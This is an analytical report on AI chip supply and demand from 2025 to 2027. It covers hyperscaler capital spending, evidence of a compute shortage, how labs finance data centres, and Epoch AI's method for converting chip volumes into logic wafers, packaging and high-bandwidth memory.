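Capital spending by the five largest US cloud and data-centre companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, has grown about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. The companies define capital spending differently in their announcements, so Epoch AI added up cash spending and new finance leases from their financial filings. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At these rates, the computing power the companies buy would grow about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3) if chips' share of the spending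 stayed constant.

On the sales estimates given earlier, buyers added about 13 million H100e in 2025. At 2.2-fold growth, they would add 29 million in 2026, taking the total sold from 20 million to about 49 million. Additions have actually grown a little faster than the formula implies, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, largely because of Blackwell.

The result depends heavily on both inputs, as this table of yearly growth in additions shows.

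| Growth in spending | Performance per dollar up 10% | Up 30% | Up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The 30% figure could be too high while memory is scarce, because more expensive memory raises the price of a chip without making it faster. The formula also assumes that chips take a constant share of spending. Axios points out that some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity, and to maintaining existing systems.

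A more basic limitation is that companies can only buy the chips that suppliers can deliver, so past spending growth partly reflects supply. A forecaster who projects that growth forward as a demand forecast and then compares it with supply is to some extent comparing supply with itself.

### Spending plans and McKinsey's estimate for 2030

Epoch AI's trend puts the five companies' capital spending at $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. The companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the projected $155.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). To reach $770 billion for the year, their spending would have to keep rising by about 14% per quarter.

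When Epoch AI first published the projection, the companies' own statements pointed to slower growth, but their plans have since caught up with it. In the spring, Alphabet expected to spend $175–185 billion, and by October it had raised this to as much as $205 billion. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) also lists about $220 billion for Amazon, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The four plans total up to $740 billion, so Oracle would need to spend only $30 billion for the group to match the trend.

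Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said it can be as much as $50 billion. At those costs, $770 billion would pay for 15 to 20 GW. If all of that capacity ran GB200s, it would hold 7 to 10 million GPUs, or 18 to 24 million H100e. The five companies also spend on things other than AI, so their true figure is lower, but there are other buyers too. The result is compatible with the growth formula's worldwide figure of 29 million H100e.

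The best-known long-range estimate is McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (2025), which forecast that the world would need 156 GW of AI data centres by 2030, including 125 GW added between 2025 and 2030. It put the cost at $5.2 trillion, with 60% going to chips and other computing hardware, 25% to power, cooling and electrical equipment, and 15% to land and buildings. McKinsey also published a lower and a higher scenario.

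| McKinsey's scenario | Capacity added, 2025–2030 | Capital spending | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained demand | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion | $47 billion |
| Middle | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion | $42 billion |
| Accelerated demand | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion | $39 billion |

McKinsey assumed that more efficient models would not reduce demand much in the long run, because developers would use the savings for more experiments and training. The largest uncertainty it named was whether companies would get enough value from AI to justify the cost. It said its total was probably too low because it left out spending by data-centre operators and model developers, which it could not separate from their research budgets.

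The middle scenario already looks low. The five big companies spent almost $0.5 trillion in 2025 and plan to spend nearly $0.8 trillion in 2026. The scenario would then leave about $1 trillion a year for 2027 to 2030, so their spending would have to stop growing almost immediately. Some of that spending isn't for AI, but other companies are building too. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the world to add 70 GW in 2028 alone, more than half of what McKinsey expected over the whole period.

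Extending the spending trend to 2030 gives a figure that seems too high. Growth of 70% a year from $770 billion would bring annual spending to $6.4 trillion, about 6% of today's world output. Demand in 2030 therefore depends mostly on when spending growth slows, which can't be determined from past data.

### Whether there is a shortage now

Demand for AI chips can mean at least three things. Economists usually mean what users would buy at today's prices if supply were unlimited. Suppliers often mean the orders they have received, and lenders care about what buyers can pay for. These can diverge, and seemed to be diverging in autumn 2026.

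Rationing is the most direct sign that users want more than they can get at current prices. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Claude were reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic made usage count faster against limits at peak times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding tool each week rose to four million.

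Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, told the magazine that AI companies preferred limits to higher prices so that everybody could still use the product. Flat-rate subscriptions also make rationing more likely, because a customer who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same. Limits on subscribers could therefore result from poor pricing as well as scarce chips.

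GPU rental prices are better evidence, since they rise and fall with the market. By May 2026, they had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17–21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*). Any increase is striking, because rents for ageing hardware normally fall as faster models arrive.

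These prices can't always be compared directly, because some indexes track transactions and others track advertised prices. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, but its median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing a transaction price from the spring with an advertised price from the autumn would show a 29% rise even if neither measure had changed.

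By late November, rental prices were moving in different directions. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. The H100 and H200 also rose that week. At its new price, a B200 in constant use would earn back its share of the cost of a $38 billion data centre in about a year. Few buyers would pay that much if they could easily get chips elsewhere, although long contracts are probably cheaper.

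Around the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Servers can go unsold even when rents are high if too few data centres are finished, because hardware would sit in warehouses while customers compete for the chips already running. Duprey (2026) says in *Wall Street May Have Lost $2.5 Trillion* that some of the buildings meant for chips on order have been planned but not built. Falling rents are harder to explain by a lack of data centres, and if they spread from the B300 to other GPUs, the case for a continuing shortage would weaken considerably.

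Revenue growth at the leading labs has also slowed. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter to $17 billion, after growing 144% the quarter before. Fortune also reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled.

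Even at its slower growth rate, Anthropic's revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year, faster than the world is adding chips. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests it was still short of computing power. OpenAI's flat revenue is more worrying for chip suppliers. Customers may want less, but OpenAI may instead have had too few chips or, after shelving one model over safety tests, too little new to sell.

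Rental prices and rationing point to a real shortage for most of 2026, and the evidence that it has ended is recent and thin. Investors have taken a gloomier view. The Information's *AI Stocks' Big Worry* said they feared a chip glut, after Nvidia's shares fell nearly 6% in a day. The shares had dropped more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). But Nvidia was also going through a leadership crisis, so the fall by itself is weak evidence about demand.

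### Orders and the few companies behind them

Order books look much stronger than share prices. Google Cloud's backlog of signed contracts nearly doubled to over $460 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost six years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% even though its latest quarterly revenue more than doubled to nearly $116 billion and it gave an upbeat outlook, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's revenue doubled to $116 billion and shares still fell 2.9%* (2026).

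The five big cloud and data-centre companies have committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count cited by The Next Web (October 2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The count covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years. A forecaster can't add this sum to annual capital spending, because some of it will become capital spending later and some has nothing to do with AI.

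Orders can exaggerate demand when many of them lead back to the same customers. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman made this point in November, when he said that many suppliers are planning around the same few buyers. If one lab negotiates with three cloud companies for capacity it needs only once, and all three order chips in the hope of winning the contract, chip suppliers see three times the real demand. During a shortage, buyers who expect to receive only part of their order also have a reason to order more than they need. Signed contracts are more reliable than plans, and Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave can be added together. But if Anthropic's growth stopped, all three companies would lose business at once.

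Orders can also understate demand. Heim notes that TSMC would risk bankruptcy if it built factories it could not keep busy, so it doesn't expand just because a customer asks for a hundred times more chips. Some of what users want therefore never becomes an accepted order.

The labs' spending gives a sense of how far data-centre construction is ahead of its customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion at an annual rate, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. Together that is about $90 billion a year. Companies that spend $770 billion on data centres in one year and want it back within five years need $154 billion a year from that investment, before running costs or profit. Other customers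 and the companies' own products will provide some of it, but much of the rest depends on the labs continuing to grow.

### What buyers can finance

Anthropic had about $895 billion of future spending commitments in November 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's report on the company's third quarter. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or others lend it the money.

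In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly that much debt behind the plan in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Most of it, $34.5 billion, is for more than 1 GW of Google TPU systems. A company that exists only for this deal borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can claim the racks if the payments stop.

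Lenders relied heavily on a supplier's guarantee. Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The largest part of this guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. Lenders charged 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last. Because the 2.75-point gap reflects both the missing guarantee and the later repayment, the guarantee alone is worth less than that.

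A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. Anthropic will use them through a company called Fluidstack, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Like Broadcom, Google benefits when more TPUs go into service.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier labs, and the repayments on this deal support that conclusion. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years takes $6.9 billion a year before interest. That was more than three-quarters of Anthropic's annualised revenue when it announced the plan, but only 15% by May 2026. However, this evidence comes from the fastest-growing lab, before its growth slowed. Lenders also accepted the risk of Anthropic not repaying, without a guarantee, on only 13% of the TPU debt.

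The Information takes the opposite view, that capital rather than computing power is the primary bottleneck. It drew on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that have to raise money for data centres long before customers pay for them. Both views may be right for different buyers, since a lab backed by Broadcom and Google can borrow on terms that a small cloud company can't.

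Even the largest companies are running short of their own cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected cash capital spending by the five big companies to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The Next Web reported that by late October heavy building had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. The big companies can borrow far more cheaply than the labs, but further growth in their spending increasingly depends on lenders.

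Suppliers are preparing for much larger loans. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU deal as the start of a programme for more than 20 GW of computing systems through 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, 20 GW could require up to $690 billion for the computing systems alone. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in the first deal, it would be guaranteeing about $600 billion of debt. A fall in demand for AI would then cut its chip sales just as those guarantees came due.

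## Converting chip numbers into wafers, packaging and memory

Buyers who can pay for AI chips still depend on TSMC and the memory companies to make the parts. To compare orders with factory output, a forecaster has to convert the number of chips ordered into the logic wafers, memory and CoWoS wafers needed to make them. A CoWoS wafer is a disc of interposers that TSMC later cuts into separate packages.

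In May 2026 Epoch AI published the most detailed public model of this conversion. It covers the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025, and late November's edition of Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still listed the same period. The central calculation is:

share of supply used = chips made × parts per chip ÷ world supply of the part

### From chips sold to chips made

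Epoch AI starts with its estimates of chip sales by type and moves them back to the time when the parts were used. It assumes TSMC finishes the logic wafers about 10 weeks before the designer sells the chip, and starts packaging, which uses the memory, about 8 weeks before the sale. A quarter has 13 weeks, so Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the logic wafers (77%) to the quarter before the sale and the rest to the quarter of the sale. It assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory to the earlier quarter.

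Sales figures also miss chips that have used up parts but have not yet been sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, made up of $8.8 billion of finished goods, $8.8 billion of partly made goods and $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of this to GPUs and divides that amount by the cost of making each chip, because accountants record inventory at cost. A B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make and sells for at least $33,000, so dividing by the selling price would give less than a fifth as many chips.

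Epoch AI treated two batches of unsold chips separately because they were so large. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. They contain 99 petabytes (PB, or million gigabytes) of memory that a model based on sales alone would leave out. Nvidia also wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s after the US restricted their export in April 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated production cost per chip, that is 600,000–700,000 chips, which matches outside reports and is evidence that the cost estimates are about right.

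Estimates for the last quarter of 2025 involve more guesswork, because many of the parts used then went into chips sold in 2026. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's January inventory and assumes that 70% of the partly made chips had already entered packaging. Google and Amazon leave unfinished chips with their suppliers, so Epoch AI has no inventory figures for them and projects their early 2026 volumes instead. It estimates 441,000 TPUs for Google, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000. Epoch AI probably underestimates both companies' memory use, because it has no data on memory stacks bought ahead of packaging.

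### How Epoch AI estimates world supply

TSMC publishes its wafer revenue for each generation of its manufacturing process, though not the number of wafers. The generations have names such as "5 nm" and the newer "3 nm", and Blackwell GPUs use a version of 5 nm. Epoch AI estimates supply as follows:

wafers = TSMC's revenue from the process ÷ price per wafer ÷ TSMC's share of world capacity

In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers and $10.08 billion from 5 nm wafers. At $20,000 per 3 nm wafer and $17,500 per 5 nm wafer, that is 400,000 and 576,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity at these generations, which gives a world total of about 1.08 million wafers for the quarter and 3.8 million for the year.

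SemiAnalysis estimates TSMC's 3 nm shipments in 2025 at 1.185 million wafers. Epoch AI's estimate is 8% higher, at 1.278 million, and the quarterly gap ranges from 4% to 13%. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer may be too low. An average of about $21,600 would remove the gap for the year and is within the range Epoch AI considers plausible. Using SemiAnalysis's figure instead would raise the four designers' share of leading-edge wafers by less than half a percentage point.

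Counting wafers by revenue can also put them in the wrong quarter. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, described how Nvidia had TSMC start H100 wafers early and store them almost finished until packaging capacity became available. TSMC could record the revenue only after completing the wafers, so a count based on revenue includes them later than when TSMC did most of the work.

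For HBM, Epoch AI scales up from one supplier at a time:

world HBM sales = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's share of the HBM market

Epoch AI estimates the quarterly HBM revenue of the whole market from SK Hynix's figures. SK Hynix said that HBM made up 40% of its DRAM revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the DRAM revenue by this percentage, then divides by Counterpoint Research's estimate of SK Hynix's share of the HBM market. Micron's occasional statements about its own HBM revenue provide a second way to estimate the total. Epoch AI checks the quarterly results against Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated the 2025 market at $36 billion.

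The estimate of packaging supply has the weakest basis, because TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI takes analysts' figures for monthly capacity at the end of each year and draws a straight line between them. For 2025 this gives about 645,000 wafers.

### What one million B300s require

The number of logic wafers depends on how many dies fit on each one. Epoch AI puts each of the B200's two dies at about 800 square millimetres (mm²), and the B300 has the same layout. A standard approximation for a wafer of usable radius r and a die of area A is:

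dies per wafer ≈ πr² ÷ A − 2πr ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of one die, and the second subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off. Epoch AI excludes 3 mm at the edge of a 300 mm wafer, so r is 147 mm and the result is 84.9 − 23.1, or about 62 dies.

Many of those dies don't work. Epoch AI estimates the yield of Blackwell dies at 40–70%, with 60% most likely. Some packages also fail, and TSMC can't recover the dies or memory inside them. Epoch AI estimates the yield of CoWoS-L packaging at 65–95%. It also says yields improved during 2025, so 90% is a reasonable figure for the B300.

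The approximation for dies works poorly for something as large as a package, so laying the packages out on the wafer gives a better count. Two dies of about 26 by 31 mm, with four memory stacks of 11 by 11 mm along each side, need an interposer of roughly 53 by 52 mm. Sixteen of these fit on a wafer in a regular grid, which gives 14.4 working packages at 90% yield. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts packaging at $1,100 per GPU, and a CoWoS-L wafer costs about $17,000, which implies a similar number, 15 good packages per wafer.

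For one million finished B300s, the formulas are:

HBM = 1,000,000 × 288 GB ÷ packaging yield

logic wafers = 2,000,000 ÷ (62 × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = 1,000,000 ÷ (16 × packaging yield)

| | No losses | Central case | Lowest yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging yield | 100% | 90% | 65% |
| Logic die yield | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| HBM | 288 PB | 320 PB | 443 PB |
| HBM stacks | 8.0m | 8.9m | 12.3m |
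| Logic wafers | 32,300 | 59,700 | 124,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 62,500 | 69,400 | 96,200 |

Losses nearly double the number of logic wafers needed in the central case but add only 11% to the memory required. TSMC can test logic dies and discard the bad ones before packaging, when each has cost a few hundred dollars. A failed package wastes about $4,300 of memory, at $15 per GB, and roughly $900 of logic.

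In the central case, the memory for a million B300s costs $4.8 billion, equal to 43% of the world's HBM supply in the fourth quarter of 2025. The same chips would have needed about 35% of that quarter's packaging capacity and 9% of its 5 nm wafers. The quarter's HBM supply was enough for 2.3 million B300s, its packaging capacity for 2.9 million and its 5 nm wafers for almost 11 million.

These ratios change with each generation of chip. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, about 109,000 wafers, could make roughly 700,000 Rubin GPUs. At that rate, a million Rubins would need about 156,000 logic wafers, 2.6 times as many as a million B300s in the central case. Lower yields on the newer process may explain some of the difference, and the estimate may also include other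 3 nm chips in each rack. Rubin has the same amount of memory as the B300, so applying the B300's ratios to Rubin would get the memory about right but badly underestimate the logic wafers needed.

### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

In Epoch AI's results, packaging was the tightest constraint until early 2025, and memory had replaced it by the second half of that year. The table gives the four designers' combined share of world supply.

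| Quarter | Packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging constraints eased because TSMC expanded quickly. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS capacity rose from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a year later, and the four designers' share had already dropped to 83% by the second quarter of 2025. Meanwhile, Nvidia was moving from the H100 to Blackwell chips with two to four times as much memory. Nvidia's use of HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole market only doubled, so its share of all HBM rose from 46% to 69%.

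In 2025, the four designers used about 87% of packaging capacity and 90% of HBM but only 10% of leading-edge logic wafers. Phones, PCs and other products used most of the remaining logic wafers. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four designers combined.

Spending on parts rose 2.4-fold in a year, and memory accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase.

| Component spending | 2024 | 2025 |
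|---|---|---|
| Memory | $12.1bn | $31.5bn |
| Packaging | $4.0bn | $8.3bn |
| Logic | $3.1bn | $7.0bn |
| Other parts | $2.8bn | $5.3bn |
| Total | $22.0bn | $52.1bn |

Memory's share of the total cost rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Varying memory costs across their likely range, with other costs held at their central values, gives ranges that don't overlap: 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end. The ranges would overlap, at 42–62% and 54–73%, if every other cost were also wrong in the opposite direction, but errors are unlikely to line up that way. An error in the price of memory would also probably affect both estimates, so the rise is more certain than either percentage.

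### The fall in Chinese purchases

The four designers' share of HBM jumped partly because China left the market. On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department announced controls on HBM sales to China (Wang, *Export Controls and HBM*), and suppliers had until 31 December to comply. In those four weeks Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). That would be enough for 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, at eight stacks each.

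Epoch AI's model contains no Chinese chips, but the rush shows up in the HBM that the model can't assign to the four designers. This remainder fell by $1.7 billion, from $2.65 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to $0.94 billion in the next quarter. If Samsung's 7 million stacks held 16 GB each and sold for $12–15 per GB, they were worth $1.3–1.7 billion, so the end of the rush could explain most or all of the drop.

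The four designers' share of the market rose from 64% to 85% between the two quarters, about half because they bought more and half because the market shrank. Their purchases grew about 15%, from $4.85 billion to $5.56 billion, while the whole market fell from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion. Had the market stayed the same size, their share would have risen to 74%.

The controls probably relieved the American shortage less than one would expect from the shares. Epoch AI assumes that most of the stacks sold to China were HBM2E, an older type that a B300 can't use. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung sold so many there because it had failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips. Samsung couldn't sell the same stacks to Nvidia instead, though losing the Chinese market gave it a strong reason to make newer memory for Nvidia.

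### Why Epoch AI's published shares differ

Epoch AI has published several versions of these results. Its first estimate, in March 2026, was that the four designers used over 90% of packaging and HBM in 2025 and about 12% of leading-edge logic. The May model gives 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for leading-edge logic.

The May shares are lower mainly because Epoch AI changed the period it used for supply. In March, it compared the parts in 2025's chips with what factories had made somewhat earlier. For logic, it assumed a lag of 16 weeks and used output from about September 2024 to August 2025. In May, it compared the parts designers used during calendar 2025 with output in that same year, when supply was larger because factories were expanding. The last column below shows the parts in the May model divided by the March supply figures.

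| | March estimate | May model | May parts ÷ March supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | over 90% | 87% | 90–97% |
| HBM | over 90% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Logic | about 12% | about 10% | 11–12% |

The change of period explains nearly all of the difference for packaging and logic. The May figures are better for judging how tight supply was in 2025 because they compare use and output in the same months.

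Epoch AI's article introducing the May model gives a third figure for AI's share of leading-edge logic, about 11% in both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 figure may only reflect a different denominator, since 10% of world supply is about 11% of TSMC's own output. That does not explain the 2024 figure, because the $3.1 billion that the designers spent on logic that year would have bought about 177,000 wafers at $17,500 each, or 7% of the 2.5 million made worldwide. The model's documentation also gives 7% for 2024, so AI's share probably rose between 2024 and 2025.

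The remaining differences are small. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives component spending in 2025 as $53 billion instead of $52 billion, and the unassigned share of HBM in late 2024 as 38% instead of 36%. It also gives a 12-week lag for logic, while the methodology gives 10 weeks. These differences seem to come from different versions of the model.

### Uncertainty in the shares

Other analysts' figures mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, against Epoch AI's 187,000, and that AMD used 52,000 in 2025, against 55,000. JP Morgan's figure for Google in 2025 is 19% higher than Epoch AI's, but it covers all of Broadcom's chips, including some for other customers. TrendForce's estimates give the four designers a combined 95% of HBM use, compared with Epoch AI's 90%.

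This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of these analysts can see TSMC's packaging capacity either. Epoch AI takes its capacity figures partly from the industry site SemiWiki, then checks its results against SemiWiki's estimates for AMD and Google. The totals for 2024 also don't match. In the model, Nvidia's 187,000 wafers were 53% of supply, which implies a total of about 350,000, but a straight line between the midpoints of the analysts' capacity figures gives only about 310,000. If the lower total is right, packaging in 2024 was even tighter than Epoch AI reports.

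The HBM shares have a different weakness because Epoch AI measures them in dollars. It estimates supply from suppliers' actual revenue, but it estimates use by multiplying gigabytes by an assumed price, so any error in that price distorts the share. If the $31.5 billion estimate of use assumes an average of $15 per GB and the true average was $14, the four designers' share in 2025 was 84%. At $17 it would have been 102%, which is impossible. Contract prices are confidential, so the true share could be several points above or below 90%.

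Dollar figures for 2026 will be harder to interpret. Epoch AI reported that HBM prices spiked early in the year, so the market would have grown in dollars even if suppliers had shipped no more memory. To estimate how many chips the memory can supply, a forecaster should first convert dollars to gigabytes using each quarter's price.

The quarterly shares are less certain than the annual ones. In about 5% of Epoch AI's simulations for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced. Their simulated use of packaging almost never exceeded production over the full year, but it often did in the first quarter, when the central estimate was 99%. The 97% for HBM in the fourth quarter depends heavily on Nvidia's inventory. Epoch AI treats all the chips that were partly made in late January as having used their parts by December, which probably makes that figure somewhat too high.

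### High use and real shortages

AI chip designers' high share of HBM use doesn't prove a shortage. Hardly anyone else buys HBM, so their share would be high even if memory were plentiful. Their share can also rise because another buyer leaves, as China did.

Supply can also be inadequate when the share is lower, because total packaging capacity combines two processes. The four designers used only about 85% of the total in the second half of 2025, but Blackwell needs the newer CoWoS-L, which stayed tight. Most other AI chips used CoWoS-S, which had capacity to spare by the middle of the year. Saleem, in *Morgan Stanley*, reports the bank's view that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity because of weak demand, and that Nvidia could have it converted to CoWoS-L. Unused CoWoS-S lines could not help Nvidia until TSMC had converted the equipment.

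AI chips took only a tenth of leading-edge logic wafers, but TSMC's factories were already busy making chips for phones and PCs. AI chip designers could still get more wafers by outbidding other customers, so Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025. That works only while there are enough other customers to outbid. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered 3 nm wafers one of the biggest limits on AI chips.

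The evidence for a real HBM shortage therefore comes from how buyers and sellers behaved. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their output for 2025, and prices rose sharply soon afterwards. Major customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines in them. Few buyers would offer this if they could get enough memory at the going price.

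## How fast high-bandwidth memory supply can grow

Manufacturers will probably ship about 50% more HBM in 2027 than in 2026. This estimate follows from two forecasts that TrendForce gave at a Goldman Sachs webinar in October, as reported by 许 (2026), in *高盛存储专家会*. TrendForce expected HBM revenue to grow more than 230%, to over $200 billion, and the average price to rise 122%:

growth in gigabytes = growth in revenue ÷ growth in price = 3.3 ÷ 2.22 ≈ 1.5

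TrendForce expects high-bandwidth memory to cost an average of $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 and $3.70 in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). With eight gigabits to a gigabyte, that is about $13.40 and $29.60 per GB. At those prices, suppliers would ship about 4,500 PB in 2026 and 6,800 PB in 2027. If 10% is lost in packaging, this is enough for 14 million chips in 2026 and 21 million in 2027 with 288 GB each, such as Nvidia's B300 or Rubin. Memory shipments would therefore grow about 1.5-fold, while the computing power of new AI chips has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. Computing power can keep growing at that rate only if chips provide much more of it per gigabyte of memory.

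### From wafer to finished stack

HBM begins as DRAM dies on a wafer. The manufacturer etches holes through the silicon and fills them with metal to make through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry power and signals between layers. It then grinds the wafer thin, adds solder bumps to both sides and stacks 8 or 12 dies on a base die, which connects them to the processor. The equipment for making TSVs is the main bottleneck in converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025). Analysts therefore count HBM capacity in TSV wafers per month.

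Each added layer is another chance to ruin the stack. In the simplest model:

stack yield = (yield of one bond) ^ (number of bonds)

If 99% of bonds succeed, 92% of 8-layer stacks work but only 89% of 12-layer stacks. Real losses grow faster with height than this calculation implies, because small misalignments that would be harmless in a short stack add up in a tall one. Patel and colleagues think manufacturers lose even more dies before stacking, partly because it is hard to deliver enough power through the TSVs to the top of the stack.

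Some of the tools for making HBM come from very few companies. Until late 2024, SK Hynix bought all its machines for bonding HBM layers from one Korean firm, Hanmi. After SK Hynix ordered from a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers in April 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that without them SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its main products within months, if not weeks. Hanmi sent the engineers back in return for a small order.

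The newest generation, HBM4, also needs a more advanced base die. SK Hynix made its own base dies through HBM3E, the type used in the B300, but relies on TSMC for HBM4, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies in its own logic factories.

Chip designers then have to test the stacks with their processors, a step called qualification. SK Hynix delivered samples of the next version, HBM4E, in the second quarter of 2026, more than a year before the planned launch of Rubin Ultra, the Nvidia chip intended to use it.

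Rubin is an example of what can go wrong during this stage. In June, Wccftech reported that Nvidia was struggling to run HBM4 at higher speeds because of poor base dies from Micron and SK Hynix. Nvidia later lowered Rubin's listed bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB per second without an announcement, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). This raises the time Rubin takes to read its full memory from 13 to 15 milliseconds. SK Hynix says its HBM4 yield is above plan. That could be true even if Wccftech's report is correct, since a stack can work at a speed below the original target. A lower target also lets Nvidia accept more of the stacks that suppliers make.

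### Why HBM competes with ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary DRAM start on the same production lines, but HBM gets far fewer gigabytes from each wafer. TSVs take up space on the die, and more dies fail:

wafers per gigabyte, relative to ordinary DRAM = density ratio × (ordinary yield ÷ HBM yield)

Patel and colleagues compared two older SK Hynix products, an ordinary DRAM that stored 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and an HBM3 that stored 0.16. The HBM3 therefore needed 1.85 times the area to store the same amount of data, before any yield losses. TrendForce usually says that HBM needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM. For that to be true at this density ratio, HBM's overall yield would have to be between 46% and 62% of ordinary DRAM's.

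Another TrendForce publication, *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), implies a slightly lower ratio. It estimates HBM's share of both wafers and output. The last column of the table gives the ratio of HBM's wafers per gigabyte to those of other DRAM.

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM gigabytes | Relative wafers per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
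| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

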